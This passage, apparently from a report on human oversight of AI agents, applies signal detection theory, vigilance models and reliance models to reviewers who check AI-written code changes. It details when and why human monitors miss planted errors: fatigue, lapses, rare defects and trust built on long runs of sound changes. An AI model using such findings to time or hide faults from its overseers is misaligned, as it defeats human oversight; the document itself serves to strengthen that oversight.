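Planting may also change d′, at least for some errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target and feedback raised the catch rate on the other displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A lower criterion should have raised false alarms too, so Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to higher sensitivity. In later experiments, the benefit was greatest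 for the kind of target planted most often, and eye tracking suggested that planting drew people's attention to items with similar features.

An earlier result partly conflicts with this. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked was a burst of common targets with feedback. The burst also increased false alarms, which suggests a lower criterion. For code review, Becker's result is a reason to plant many kinds of defect. If a team plants only off-by-one errors, its reviewers may get better at finding those but stay just as likely to miss an omitted requirement.

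### A field experiment with rare blood cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an organisation can move the criterion without changing how common the targets are in the real work. On DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images, 290 participants looked for cancerous "blast" cells among white blood cells. A third of the images were test items, and participants saw the correct answer after each one. The rest represented the real work and came without feedback.

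Blast cells made up 20% of the real work in every condition. They made up 20% of the test items for some participants and 50% for others. In each group, some participants answered yes or no and others gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

When 20% of the test items were blasts, participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The real work was the same in both groups, so participants had set their criterion partly by the feedback.

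Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities after the fact. If a participant stated the probability p, the corrected probability q came from

ln[q/(1 − q)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β.

The researchers fitted α and β to each participant's answers on the test items. α stretches or compresses the person's judgements, and β moves them all towards or away from "blast".

In the group with 20% blasts in the feedback, correcting each person's judgements separately raised the miss rate to 58% and lowered the false-alarm rate to about 3%. The researchers counted a cell as a blast if its probability exceeded 50%, which may explain the rise in misses. In signal detection theory, that cut-off maximises accuracy for a well-calibrated judge, but it misses many targets when they are rare. The rates before correction imply a d′ (ability to tell blasts from other cells) of about 1.5 and a c (reluctance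 to flag) of about 0.4. After correction, c was about 1.0, close to the accuracy-maximising value of 0.9. A team that cares more about misses than false alarms should therefore flag outputs at a probability well below 50%.

The researchers then averaged nine people's corrected probabilities for each image and applied the correction again to the averages. Misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms stayed at about 3%. By comparison, majority votes among nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, and image-recognition models trained on those votes missed 24%, so most of the bias passed from the labellers to the models.

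Adding people without a correction can increase misses. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students classified the same kind of cells, with blasts in only 10% of images. Individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and majority votes of seven students missed more. Majority voting cancels errors that differ from person to person but reinforces a shared reluctance to flag.

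These participants could judge an image at a glance, and the 20% prevalence was ten times that in the running example. The closest equivalent for code would be to give reviewers feedback on equal numbers of planted faulty changes and changes known to be sound. The experiment suggests that this would lower their criterion on ordinary changes, but it doesn't show how much this would help someone who has to work out what a program does.

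### What moves ability and readiness to flag in AI oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, and that signal detection theory can show what helps or hinders them. They expect features of the task, the AI system and the person to affect both sensitivity and response bias (the tendency to report an error given the same evidence). Their argument is conceptual, so these expectations are hypotheses to test.

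The later framework by Gaube and colleagues describes some of these features in more detail. Overseers must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training make that information harder to notice. Prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect how overseers interpret it. Signal detection theory suggests whether each factor would mainly affect d′ or c in code review, although the framework itself does not make this link.

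| Factor | Example | Likely main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task: time | 2.4 minutes for each change | Less time lowers d′ |
| System: information | The specification is missing from the screen | Lowers d′ |
| Person: expertise | The reviewer doesn't know the programming language | Lowers d′ |
| Task: prevalence | Defects become rarer | Raises c |
| Person: perceived costs | Colleagues complain about rejected changes | Raises c |

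Some factors could affect either d′ or the criterion, c. A long explanation from the AI might hide a fault, which would lower d′, or it might reassure the reviewer about every change, faulty or not, which would raise c. *Beyond Accuracy* tested a version of this question on language-model overseers and found that longer records of an AI's procedure shifted c. People would need to be tested separately. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that displaying an AI's recommendation can change how much evidence a person requires, even when overall performance stays the same. A comparison of two review screens should therefore report both d′ and c. Both can also drift over a working shift.

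Fairness is a harder problem because applying the theory requires knowing which outputs are faulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker say that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that the various definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. Rejecting a hiring recommendation might therefore count as catching an error under one definition and as a false alarm under another.

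*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same mathematics to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, and *Can we trust the judge* proposes applying it to judges in AI debates.

### A diagnosis from planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides both rates needed to calculate d′ and c for people checking AI output. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that any scores had been altered.

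Dong and colleagues counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. On that basis the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the 80 scores that the AI had got about right. These rates give

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.7.

The full range of agreement ratings gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.77. This implies a d′ of 1.0 under the standard assumptions, so the two calculations give similar results.

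The experts leaned towards accepting the AI's scores, but the larger problem was their limited ability to tell good scores from bad. As an illustration, the table applies their figures to the 200 code changes.

| | Catch rate | Defects caught (of 4) | False alarms (of 196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured (d′ = 1.1, c = 0.7) | 44% | 1.8 | 20 |
| More suspicious (d′ = 1.1, c = 0) | 71% | 2.9 | 56 |
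| More able (d′ = 2, c = 0.7) | 61% | 2.4 | 8 |

If warned to be more suspicious, these experts would catch more errors, but they would then reject more than a quarter of sound outputs. Raising d′ would reduce both missed errors and wrongful rejections. For a teaching video, that might mean linking each AI score to the moment that supports it, so the expert can check it quickly.

Larger errors were easier to detect. Experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. With the same 10% false alarm rate, d′ rises from 0.7 to 1.4 across that range. A single d′ for all errors is therefore an average that depends on which errors are included.

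A d′ this low helps explain why a human check can make an AI system's results worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and asks how often doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In every 100 cases, doctors who did as well as the EduPanel experts would flag 4.4 of the ten wrong diagnoses and nine of the 90 right ones. If they then corrected all the wrong diagnoses they had flagged but replaced all the right ones they had flagged with mistakes, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 85%. Sending flagged cases for a second opinion would avoid much of that loss.

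The EduPanel estimate has two weaknesses. A single researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided which scores were correct, although other ways of setting the correct scores gave almost the same area under the curve. Pooling the experts may also make them look less able than they are. For example, if two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one is very suspicious (c = −1) and the other very accepting (c = 1), their average catch rate is 74% and their average false alarm rate is 26%, which together imply a d′ of only 1.3. Estimating d′ for each person, or fitting a model that allows criteria to differ between people, is better.

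Still, the programmers in the study by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, who also checked AI output, scored even lower. They rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3.

### Whether reviewers know when they are wrong

A reviewer who misses an error but feels unsure about the verdict can pass the output to someone else. This works only if confidence is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A simple correlation between confidence and accuracy is a poor test of this, because it also depends on the reviewer's ability (d′) and readiness to flag (c). A reviewer with a high d′, for example, has more clear-cut cases to be confident about.

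In 2012, the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence tracks whether they are right. It is calculated from how often the person is confident when right and when wrong. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge, who uses all the available evidence to set their confidence, would need to produce the same pattern. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person's confidence reflects all the evidence behind their verdicts. If it is 0, their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right.

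For example, a reviewer might have a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. An ideal judge with those values who was highly confident in 59% of right verdicts would be highly confident in only 14% of wrong ones. If the reviewer is instead highly confident in 45% of right verdicts and 22% of wrong ones, their meta-d′ is about 1, half their d′. They can tell faulty changes from sound ones fairly well, but they are much worse at knowing which of their own verdicts to doubt.

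Dissanayake's participants were almost as confident when they had failed to fix a hidden defect as when they had fixed it. That suggests a low meta-d′ for such defects, though the experiment had too few verdicts per person to estimate it. If meta-d′ is near 0, sending a reviewer's least confident approvals to a second reader will find no more misses than sending a random sample. Meta-d′ is also relevant to AISI's question of whether developers should give confident raters more weight.

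### What d′ and c leave out

A low d′ can have different causes, and d′ alone does not show which one applies. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss to incomplete search, in which the radiologist never looks at the area around the cancer. Radiologists miss other cancers after looking straight at them.

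Forecasts can go wrong if they rely only on a reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate. A code reviewer might open the faulty file half the time, always recognise the defect there, and flag 2% of sound changes for unrelated reasons. Someone who reads everything with a d′ of 2 and a c of 1 would have almost the same two rates. If a manager asks both to be more suspicious, signal detection theory correctly predicts that the careful reader will catch more defects. It would predict the same for the first reviewer, who will instead mostly raise more false alarms unless suspicion also leads them to open more files.

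The theory also treats each output as a single stimulus with one level of suspicion, which suits a blood cell better than a long program. Suppose a reviewer judges a code change one passage at a time and flags the change if any passage looks wrong. The reviewer flags 75% of faulty passages and 1% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 3 for each passage. If the change has five passages and one is faulty, d′ for the whole change is about 2.4. With 20 passages it falls to about 1.7, because the reviewer now wrongly flags 18% of sound changes.

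The reviewer reads every passage equally well in both cases. A team that compared only whole changes would therefore wrongly conclude that long changes impair the reviewer's judgement. If the team records which passage prompted each flag, it can discard lucky catches and estimate d′ for each passage instead of each whole change.

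## Modelling attention over a working shift

Signal detection theory gives a reviewer one d′ and one criterion for a whole batch of work, but the reviewer may check the 180th change of the day less well than the fifth. People miss more rare events as a long watch goes on, and psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's two-hour test for it, described in *A review of visual sustained attention* (Huang, Li and Zhang, 2023), participants watched a pointer step round a clock face and had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance.

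In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018) note that performance usually drops within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half the drop in the first 15. Their 32 participants spent 40 minutes watching for "jets" on a collision course. A new picture appeared every two seconds, and 3.3% showed a collision. Between the first and third ten-minute blocks, average d′ fell from 3.88 to 3.13 and the criterion rose from 0.22 to 0.48. Neither changed reliably after that. Under standard signal-detection assumptions, these averages imply that the catch rate fell from about 96% to 86%. The fall in d′ accounts for somewhat more of this than the rise in the criterion does.

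### Rival explanations

The most popular explanation for why vigilance declines over time is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the resource recovers. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls this account vague and at best qualitative. The mind-wandering account is that people's attention drifts elsewhere because the task is monotonous and gives them too little to think about.

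Resource-control theory combines the two. It holds that people's capacity stays the same, but keeping it on the task takes effort, and their control weakens with time. *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* proposes a related loss of control, in which the goal of the task fades if a person holds it in mind without interruption. In its experiment, observers memorised digits before a visual task. Those who recalled the digits only at the end got much worse at the task over time, while those who also recalled them during it did not.

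People may instead learn during the session that targets are rare and raise their criterion for reporting one, as they do in the prevalence effect, without any failure of attention.

A catch rate and a false alarm rate can't separate these explanations, because lapses of attention distort both d′ and c. Some researchers therefore vary how obvious the target is and plot the share of "yes" answers at each level, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A higher criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower ability makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who isn't paying attention misses even the most obvious target.

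Studies of this kind mostly attribute the vigilance decrement to changes in lapses and the response criterion. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021) found decisive evidence that lapses increased, strong evidence that the criterion rose, and only weak evidence that ability fell. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, reached a similar conclusion. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* and *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* found that people also change how they guess during a lapse. The evidence counts against a steady loss of the ability to tell targets from non-targets, but it doesn't show why lapses increase. Depletion, boredom and weakening control all remain possible causes.

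### How lapses lower the catch rate

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a model that is easy to apply to a reviewer. On each item, the person is either attentive and judges the evidence, or inattentive and guesses. If ℓ is the share of items on which the reviewer lapses, h the catch rate when attentive and g the chance of flagging an item during a lapse, then

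catch rate = (1 − ℓ) × h + ℓ × g.

The same formula gives the false alarm rate if the attentive false alarm rate replaces h. In the running example, suppose the reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 when attentive, so they catch 84% of defects. During a lapse, the reviewer approves whatever is on the screen, so g is 0. These numbers are illustrative.

| | 5% lapses (morning) | 25% lapses (late afternoon) |
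|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 63% |
| Defects caught, at four a day | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| False alarms, at 196 sound changes a day | 30 | 23 |
| d′ calculated from the two rates | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| c calculated from the two rates | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Only the lapse rate changed, but a manager who saw just the last two rows would conclude that the reviewer had become less able and more reluctant to flag changes.

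Planting some very obvious errors would show whether the reviewer is lapsing or has become more reluctant to flag errors. A reluctant reviewer with a criterion of 0.67 would also have a catch rate of 63%, but would still catch about 99% of errors with a d′ of 4. A reviewer who lapses on a quarter of changes would catch only 75% of those obvious errors. They are therefore useful for testing attention, even though they are a poor test of skill.

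Some lapses are probably unavoidable, so a reviewer model should include them even at the start of a shift. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible.

### Skipped cycles in ACT-R

The modeller estimates the lapse rate in this formula without explaining what causes lapses. ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that simulates memory, attention and action, offers a mechanism that could produce them. It represents thinking as a series of cycles, each lasting about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, several possible actions compete, such as waiting, attending to a stimulus or responding. Each action has a utility, a number for how useful it is in the current situation, and random noise makes the utility vary from cycle to cycle.

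If several actions pass a minimum utility, the chance of choosing action i is

e^(Uᵢ/(√2 × s)) / Σⱼ e^(Uⱼ/(√2 × s)),

where Uᵢ is its utility, s sets the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all the actions that pass. If no action passes, nothing happens in that cycle. Researchers call the skipped cycle a microlapse.

Fatigue makes skipped cycles more likely by lowering utility. In *Functional Equivalence of Sleep Loss and Time on Task Effects in Sustained Attention*, Veksler and Gunzelmann (2018) model the effect of time on task with two equations:

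utility: U = υ × λ^n × (1 + t)^ρ

threshold: T = τ × (1 + t)^κ.

Here υ and τ are the starting values, t is the time on the task in minutes, and n is the number of cycles skipped in a row. The exponents ρ and κ are negative, so both utility and threshold fall with time. The falling threshold represents an effort to compensate. It lets the person keep acting on weaker utilities, but it also leads to more inappropriate actions. This threshold is separate from the criterion c.

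Since λ is a little below 1, each skipped cycle lowers utility further and makes another skip more likely. *A Unified Model of Fatigue in a Cognitive Architecture* (Khosroshahi, Salvucci and colleagues, 2019) explains that n returns to zero once an action succeeds. A new stimulus can also reset it.

Borghetti, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, fitted this model to data from 34 people who pressed a key whenever a counter appeared during a ten-minute test. The average values were 3.82 for υ, 0.88 for λ, −0.20 for ρ and −0.15 for κ, with τ fixed at 2. Utility therefore starts 1.82 above the threshold, and the gap narrows to 0.97 after ten minutes. If only one action is available, the chance of skipping the next cycle is 1/(1 + e^((U − T)/s)). With an illustrative s of 0.5, that chance rises from about 3% at the start to about 13% after ten minutes.

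| Cycles already skipped in a row | Chance of skipping the next, at the start | Chance of skipping the next, after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 13% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 30% |
| 3 | 23% | 39% |

One skipped cycle delays a response by only a twentieth of a second, but a long run of skipped cycles can last until the stimulus has gone, so the person misses it. Borghetti and colleagues report that, in the data Veksler and Gunzelmann modelled, the share of responses slower than half a second rose from 1% early in the task to over 5% by the end, and that the model reproduced this rise well.

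### Does a more demanding task tire people faster?

The microlapse model attributes the decrement to a single general resource, the control of goal-directed thinking. Traditional resource theory assumes several resources, including one for memory, so it predicts a steeper decline when people have to compare what they see with a standard held in memory. Older experiments often found this steeper decline.

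Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) tested the two predictions in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement*. Every two seconds for 40 minutes, students saw two small letters, each a "p" or a "d" in red or blue, placed so far apart that the students had to look at each in turn. One group of 28 had to remember a target, a red "p" with a blue "d". Another group of 29 only had to compare the two letters on the screen. Targets appeared in 40 of the 1,200 trials. Before the main task, the researchers adjusted each student's display time for the letters until all the students performed at about the same level.

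Both groups detected fewer targets over time, and neither declined faster. When the researchers counted responses slower than 1.5 seconds as misses, the memory group scored worse overall, because remembering the target slowed its responses. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that such deadlines may explain the steeper declines in older studies. Their data only partly support this, because the deadline lowered the memory group's accuracy by a similar amount throughout rather than making its decline steeper.

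In *Modeling Short-term Fatigue Decrements in the Successive/Simultaneous Discrimination Task*, Curley and Morris had 24 people do both kinds of task with pairs of lines, and again the memory demand made no reliable difference. Their model fitted the data better with the fatigue terms included. People varied widely in their starting utility but little in how quickly fatigue lowered it. If this holds for reviewers, a team could estimate a starting utility for each person and a single rate of fatigue for everyone.

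The microlapse model also predicts that slowing builds up within a trial, because one skipped cycle makes the next more likely. Eye tracking in the 2018 experiment partly supported this. As the session went on, participants looked at both letters less often and took longer to find the first letter, move to the second and respond. Responding slowed the most, but moving to the second letter slowed no more than finding the first.

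The model fits false alarms less well. Its falling threshold should produce more of them over time, but they fell in both groups, from about 2% to 1.3%. The students apparently also became more reluctant to respond. A model of a reviewer would therefore need both a mechanism for lapses and a response criterion that adapts to the prevalence of errors.

### Rest, reward and sleep

In the basic equations, fatigue only accumulates, which makes it hard to explain why the decrement is worse when items arrive faster. *A Comprehensive Computational Model of Sustained Attention* (Gartenberg, 2016) reports this effect in two experiments and proposes a version in which the resource also recovers, through short opportunistic rests between items and through internal rewards such as the satisfaction of learning. Slower work leaves more chances to rest. External motivation, however, made no difference to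 the decrement. Participants also slowed more at the early stages of a trial than at the late ones, the opposite of the 2018 result, so it remains unclear whether lapses build up within a trial.

Borghetti and colleagues added motivation differently, by replacing the time-on-task term for utility with the strength of fast brain waves at the front of the head, which they treat as a sign of effort. The version that used a new measurement for every trial fitted response times better than the original model, although the brain waves alone barely correlated with those times. Few employers could measure reviewers' brain waves, and many of those should not do it.

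Khosroshahi and colleagues combined sleep loss and time on task in one model. When they multiplied the two effects, they found no settings that fitted both moderate fatigue and days without sleep, but adding the effects worked better. They also changed the penalty for skipped cycles so that a short run of them has little effect but a long run stops the model from acting at all. One set of parameters then gave a reasonable fit to data from 13 people kept awake for 88 hours and 20 people who did a 35-minute test. Under this model, a reviewer who slept badly starts the day closer to the threshold.

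Researchers disagree about whether fatigue from sleep loss and fatigue from time on task share a mechanism. In *No Evidence That Sleep Deprivation Effects and the Vigilance Decrement Are Functionally Equivalent*, Altmann (2018) argued that Veksler and Gunzelmann's behavioural data did little to constrain theory, and that their modelling, if anything, supported separate mechanisms. Gunzelmann and Veksler (2018) defended their claim in *Further Evidence That Sleep Deprivation Effects and the Vigilance Decrement Are Functionally Equivalent*.

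### Monitoring for rare failures

Most of these experiments show one simple picture at a time. The task in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) is closer to supervising an automated system. Dots moved along marked paths towards an object in the middle of the screen and normally turned away before reaching it. If a dot of the relevant colour failed to turn, the participant had to press a button to prevent a collision. In the active condition, 50% of the relevant dots failed to turn, compared with 6% in the monitoring condition. Each condition lasted about 30 minutes, split into 110-second blocks.

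In the first block, participants missed 29% of the failures in the active condition and 40% in the monitoring condition. Active misses then fell to about 17%, while monitoring misses rose to as much as 76% by the final block. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues warn against relying on any single monitoring block, because each contained only two targets per person. With 21 participants, the 76% is based on about 42 targets, so the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either side, even if we treat every target as independent. The upward trend over many blocks is stronger evidence than the final figure. Some of that trend may reflect participants learning how rare failures were, since the two conditions differed in prevalence.

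The researchers also recorded the magnetic fields produced by participants' brains and trained a program to estimate a dot's distance from the central object using these signals. The program's estimates were less accurate for dots that participants went on to miss. From this difference, the researchers could predict with 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, whether a participant would miss a dot that had been visible for only 80 milliseconds. Accuracy rose to about 65% as the dot neared the turning point.

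This result is scientifically notable, but a similar detector would be weak as an alarm. Suppose a reviewer misses one defect a day among 200 changes, and the detector correctly classifies 65% of misses and 65% of correct verdicts. It would raise about 70 false alerts a day and still fail to flag about a third of the misses.

### Where the reviewer looks

An alert reviewer can also miss an error by never looking at the evidence for it. In the early 2000s the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict how pilots divide their gaze among instruments. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. For each area of a display,

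attention = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value.

Salience is how strongly the area stands out. Effort is the work needed to look there, such as a large eye movement or an extra click. Expectancy is how often the person expects new information there, and value is how much that information matters to the task. The weights s, ef, ex and v set how much each factor counts. An ideal observer would follow only expectancy and value, so salience and effort show where a poor layout draws people away from what they should check.

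Suppose a code-review tool puts its security warnings in a separate tab. The table lists invented scores from 0 to 3 for four areas. Every weight is 1, and each area's share of attention is its total divided by the sum of all four totals.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 40% |
| Agent's summary | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 30% |
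| Test results | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| Security warnings | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 10% |

The warnings matter as much as the code, but they get only a quarter as much attention because they are hard to reach and the reviewer rarely finds anything in them. Moving them next to the changed code would cut the effort of reaching them to 0 and raise their share of attention to 18%. Making them stand out as much as the agent's summary would raise it to 25%. If most warnings were false, though, the reviewer would learn to value them less, and some of the gain would be lost.

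SEEV would predict many misses for a warning placed where the reviewer rarely looks, even at the start of a shift, when the microlapse model predicts few. SEEV doesn't predict whether the reviewer will understand what they see. Logs of which tabs reviewers open would be an easy first test of its predictions.

### From two-second trials to a day of code review

In most of these experiments, each item appears for two seconds or less and then disappears. A code change stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so a skipped cycle delays the decision but needn't cause a miss. With the illustrative settings used above, skipped cycles would stretch a 2.4-minute check to about 2.7 minutes after ten minutes of work. At that pace, 200 changes would take about an hour longer. A reviewer who can't stay late has to read less of each change, much as the tired students in the 2018 experiment more often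 failed to look at both letters. A daily quota may therefore cause misses even when no single item has a deadline. This is an extrapolation from a model of decisions that take less than a second.

Letting reviewers take more time may not entirely remove the decrement. Haubert and colleagues cite evidence that it occurs even when people can confirm and correct their answers.

How well people sustain attention depends on the content of the task as well as its pace. Gyles and colleagues used a task slightly closer to review work than most, because it requires judgement about meaning. For 12 minutes, 180 people looked at sets of four three-digit numbers and judged whether each set reflected normal or malicious network activity. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four, but participants also got better at estimating the average of the numbers. The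 two effects partly cancelled out, and the catch rate hardly changed. Among earlier studies with symbols and digits, some found the usual decline, others found little or none, and one found that detection improved when the rule was complex. Reviewing code might hold attention better than watching a clock hand, or its difficulty might tire people sooner.

The experiments are also much shorter than a shift. Borghetti and colleagues estimated ρ at −0.20, while Veksler and Gunzelmann's longer test gave −0.05. After eight hours, utility would have fallen by 71% under the first value and 27% under the second. Neither figure is a usable forecast, particularly because real reviewers take lunch breaks.

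Evidence from actual review work doesn't fill the gap. Busy baggage screeners' catch rate fell after ten minutes, but their task was visual search. Approvals on GitHub rose over many reviews, and Dissanayake's participants did only a few short tasks.

A team can measure the effect on its own reviewers by planting errors throughout the day and randomly assigning changes to morning or afternoon, so that neither half gets harder work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 63% in the share of planted errors caught, it would need to plant about 110 in each half of the day. At eight per reviewer per day, that takes one reviewer 28 working days, or five reviewers about six. If reviewers miss obvious errors in the afternoon, lapses in attention are the likely cause. If they miss only subtle errors and also raise fewer false alarms, they have probably become more reluctant to flag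 errors.

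## Modelling how experience with an AI system shapes reliance

A reviewer who has just approved 50 sound changes from the same agent has some reason to read the next one less closely, because checking takes time and recent experience suggests it will find nothing. A fully alert reviewer may therefore check less as the successes accumulate, without the microlapses that fatigue models describe.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Forecasting when reviewers will miss errors requires a model of their reliance, and trust matters only if it helps predict that reliance.

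Instance-based learning predicts reliance without any special mechanism for trust. Like *CoAX*, it assumes that people decide by recalling similar past cases, each made up of a situation, a choice and an outcome. If acting on the system's output has mostly gone well in those cases, a person acts on it again.

### Activation, matching and blending

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built such a model in ACT-R, using three equations. The first gives a remembered case i its activation, or how readily it comes to mind:

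Aᵢ = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d)) + noise.

Here tⱼ is the time since the person's jth encounter with the case, and the sum runs over all encounters. The decay parameter d sets how fast memories fade, and σ sets the size of the random noise. Cases the person has encountered often and recently therefore have high activation.

The second equation, called partial matching, lowers the score of cases that differ from the present one:

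Mᵢ = Aᵢ + Σₖ MP × Sim(xₖ, vᵢₖ).

Mᵢ is the match score. For each feature k of the situation, xₖ is its present value and vᵢₖ its value in the remembered case. Sim is 0 if the two values are identical and −1 if they are as different as possible. MP, the mismatch penalty, sets how much a difference matters.

A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

Pᵢ = e^(Mᵢ/τ) / Σₘ e^(Mₘ/τ),

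where the sum runs over all the remembered cases m. With a low temperature τ, the best-matching cases dominate. *Credit Assignment* (2023), a paper on instance-based learning, gives the usual setting, τ = σ√2.

The third equation, called blending, combines the outcomes oᵢ of the remembered cases into one expectation:

V = the value that minimises Σᵢ Pᵢ × Sim(V, oᵢ)².

If similarity falls in proportion to the difference between two outcomes, V is the weighted average of the outcomes, Σᵢ Pᵢoᵢ. Scoring each success as 1 and each failure as 0 makes V the reliability the person expects from the system.

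### One retrieval, and the recovery after it

Suppose, as an illustration, that a code reviewer remembers two changes much like the one on the screen. The agent got one wrong two trials ago and one right 50 trials ago. With the ACT-R defaults of 0.5 for d and 0.25 for σ, and leaving out the random noise, the activations are

failure: ln(2^(−0.5)) = −0.35

success: ln(50^(−0.5)) = −1.96.

The temperature is 0.25√2, or about 0.354, so the failure outweighs the success by a factor of e^(1.61/0.354), or about 95. The reviewer therefore expects the agent to be right only 1% of the time and should read the change very carefully. If every later change is sound and the reviewer learns this, the reviewer's expectations recover quickly.

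| Sound changes since then | Expected reliability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 8 | 98% |

After eight successes, the reviewer expects 98% of changes to be sound, which matches the agent's true reliability in the running example, and the expectation keeps rising. After 50 sound changes in a row, the reviewer expects faults in about 0.15% of changes, when the true rate is 2%. Over a long run the expectations average out to the true rate, but the reviewer expects too many faults for a short time after each failure and then too few for a long time. The model therefore predicts that reviewers will miss defects most often when the last known failure was long ago.

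With partial matching, the forecast also depends on the content of the change. If the mismatch penalty is 1, a past case that differs completely from the current one on one feature has about a seventeenth of the weight it would otherwise have. If the recent failure was in database code and the current change is to a web page, the failure outweighs an old success with a web page by less than six to one, instead of 95 to one, so the reviewer is still suspicious but less so.

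These figures assume that the reviewer stores each change as a separate case, but ACT-R merges cases that are identical in every stored feature. If a reviewer sees 50 successes and then one failure, expected reliability falls to 61% with separate cases. It stays at 99.9% if the 50 successes are identical and merge into one very active memory. Separate cases seem the better assumption because code changes vary, but this depends on how much detail reviewers remember. A modeller should choose between the two versions before looking at the data, since they predict very different reactions to a failure.

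### The drone search study

Lebiere's team applied the model to a task in which people searched aerial images from drones for a red circle. On each trial, the participant first chose between two sources of help. An automated assistant immediately showed an arrow meant to point to the target, but it pointed to the wrong place on 30% of trials. A human "commander" was always right but took five seconds to answer.

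Before choosing, participants saw the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The assistant failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. Only participants who saw both facts could in principle predict every failure.

Each simulated participant recalled earlier trials with similar cues, estimated the search time with each source of help and chose the faster one. If it chose the assistant, it estimated from memory whether the arrow would be right and decided whether to follow it. It stored the result as a new case. Lebiere and colleagues left all parameters at their defaults, gave the model three practice cases to start from, and ran 20 simulated participants per condition through 143 trials. They compared the results with data from 16 people in an earlier experiment.

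| Information shown | Simulated participants chose the assistant | Their estimate of its reliability | People's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 72% | 77% | 75% |
| Number of sensors | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| Both, as a graphic | 82% | 81% | 80% |

People and simulated participants both overestimated the assistant's reliability, which was 70%. One explanation, based on the model, is that they mostly used the assistant when the cues looked good, so their memories contained a favourable sample of its work. Lebiere and colleagues also report that the simulated choices tracked the assistant's failures about as well as people's did. When simulated participants with both cues chose the commander, the assistant would have been wrong 81% of the time, compared with 48% for those with one cue.

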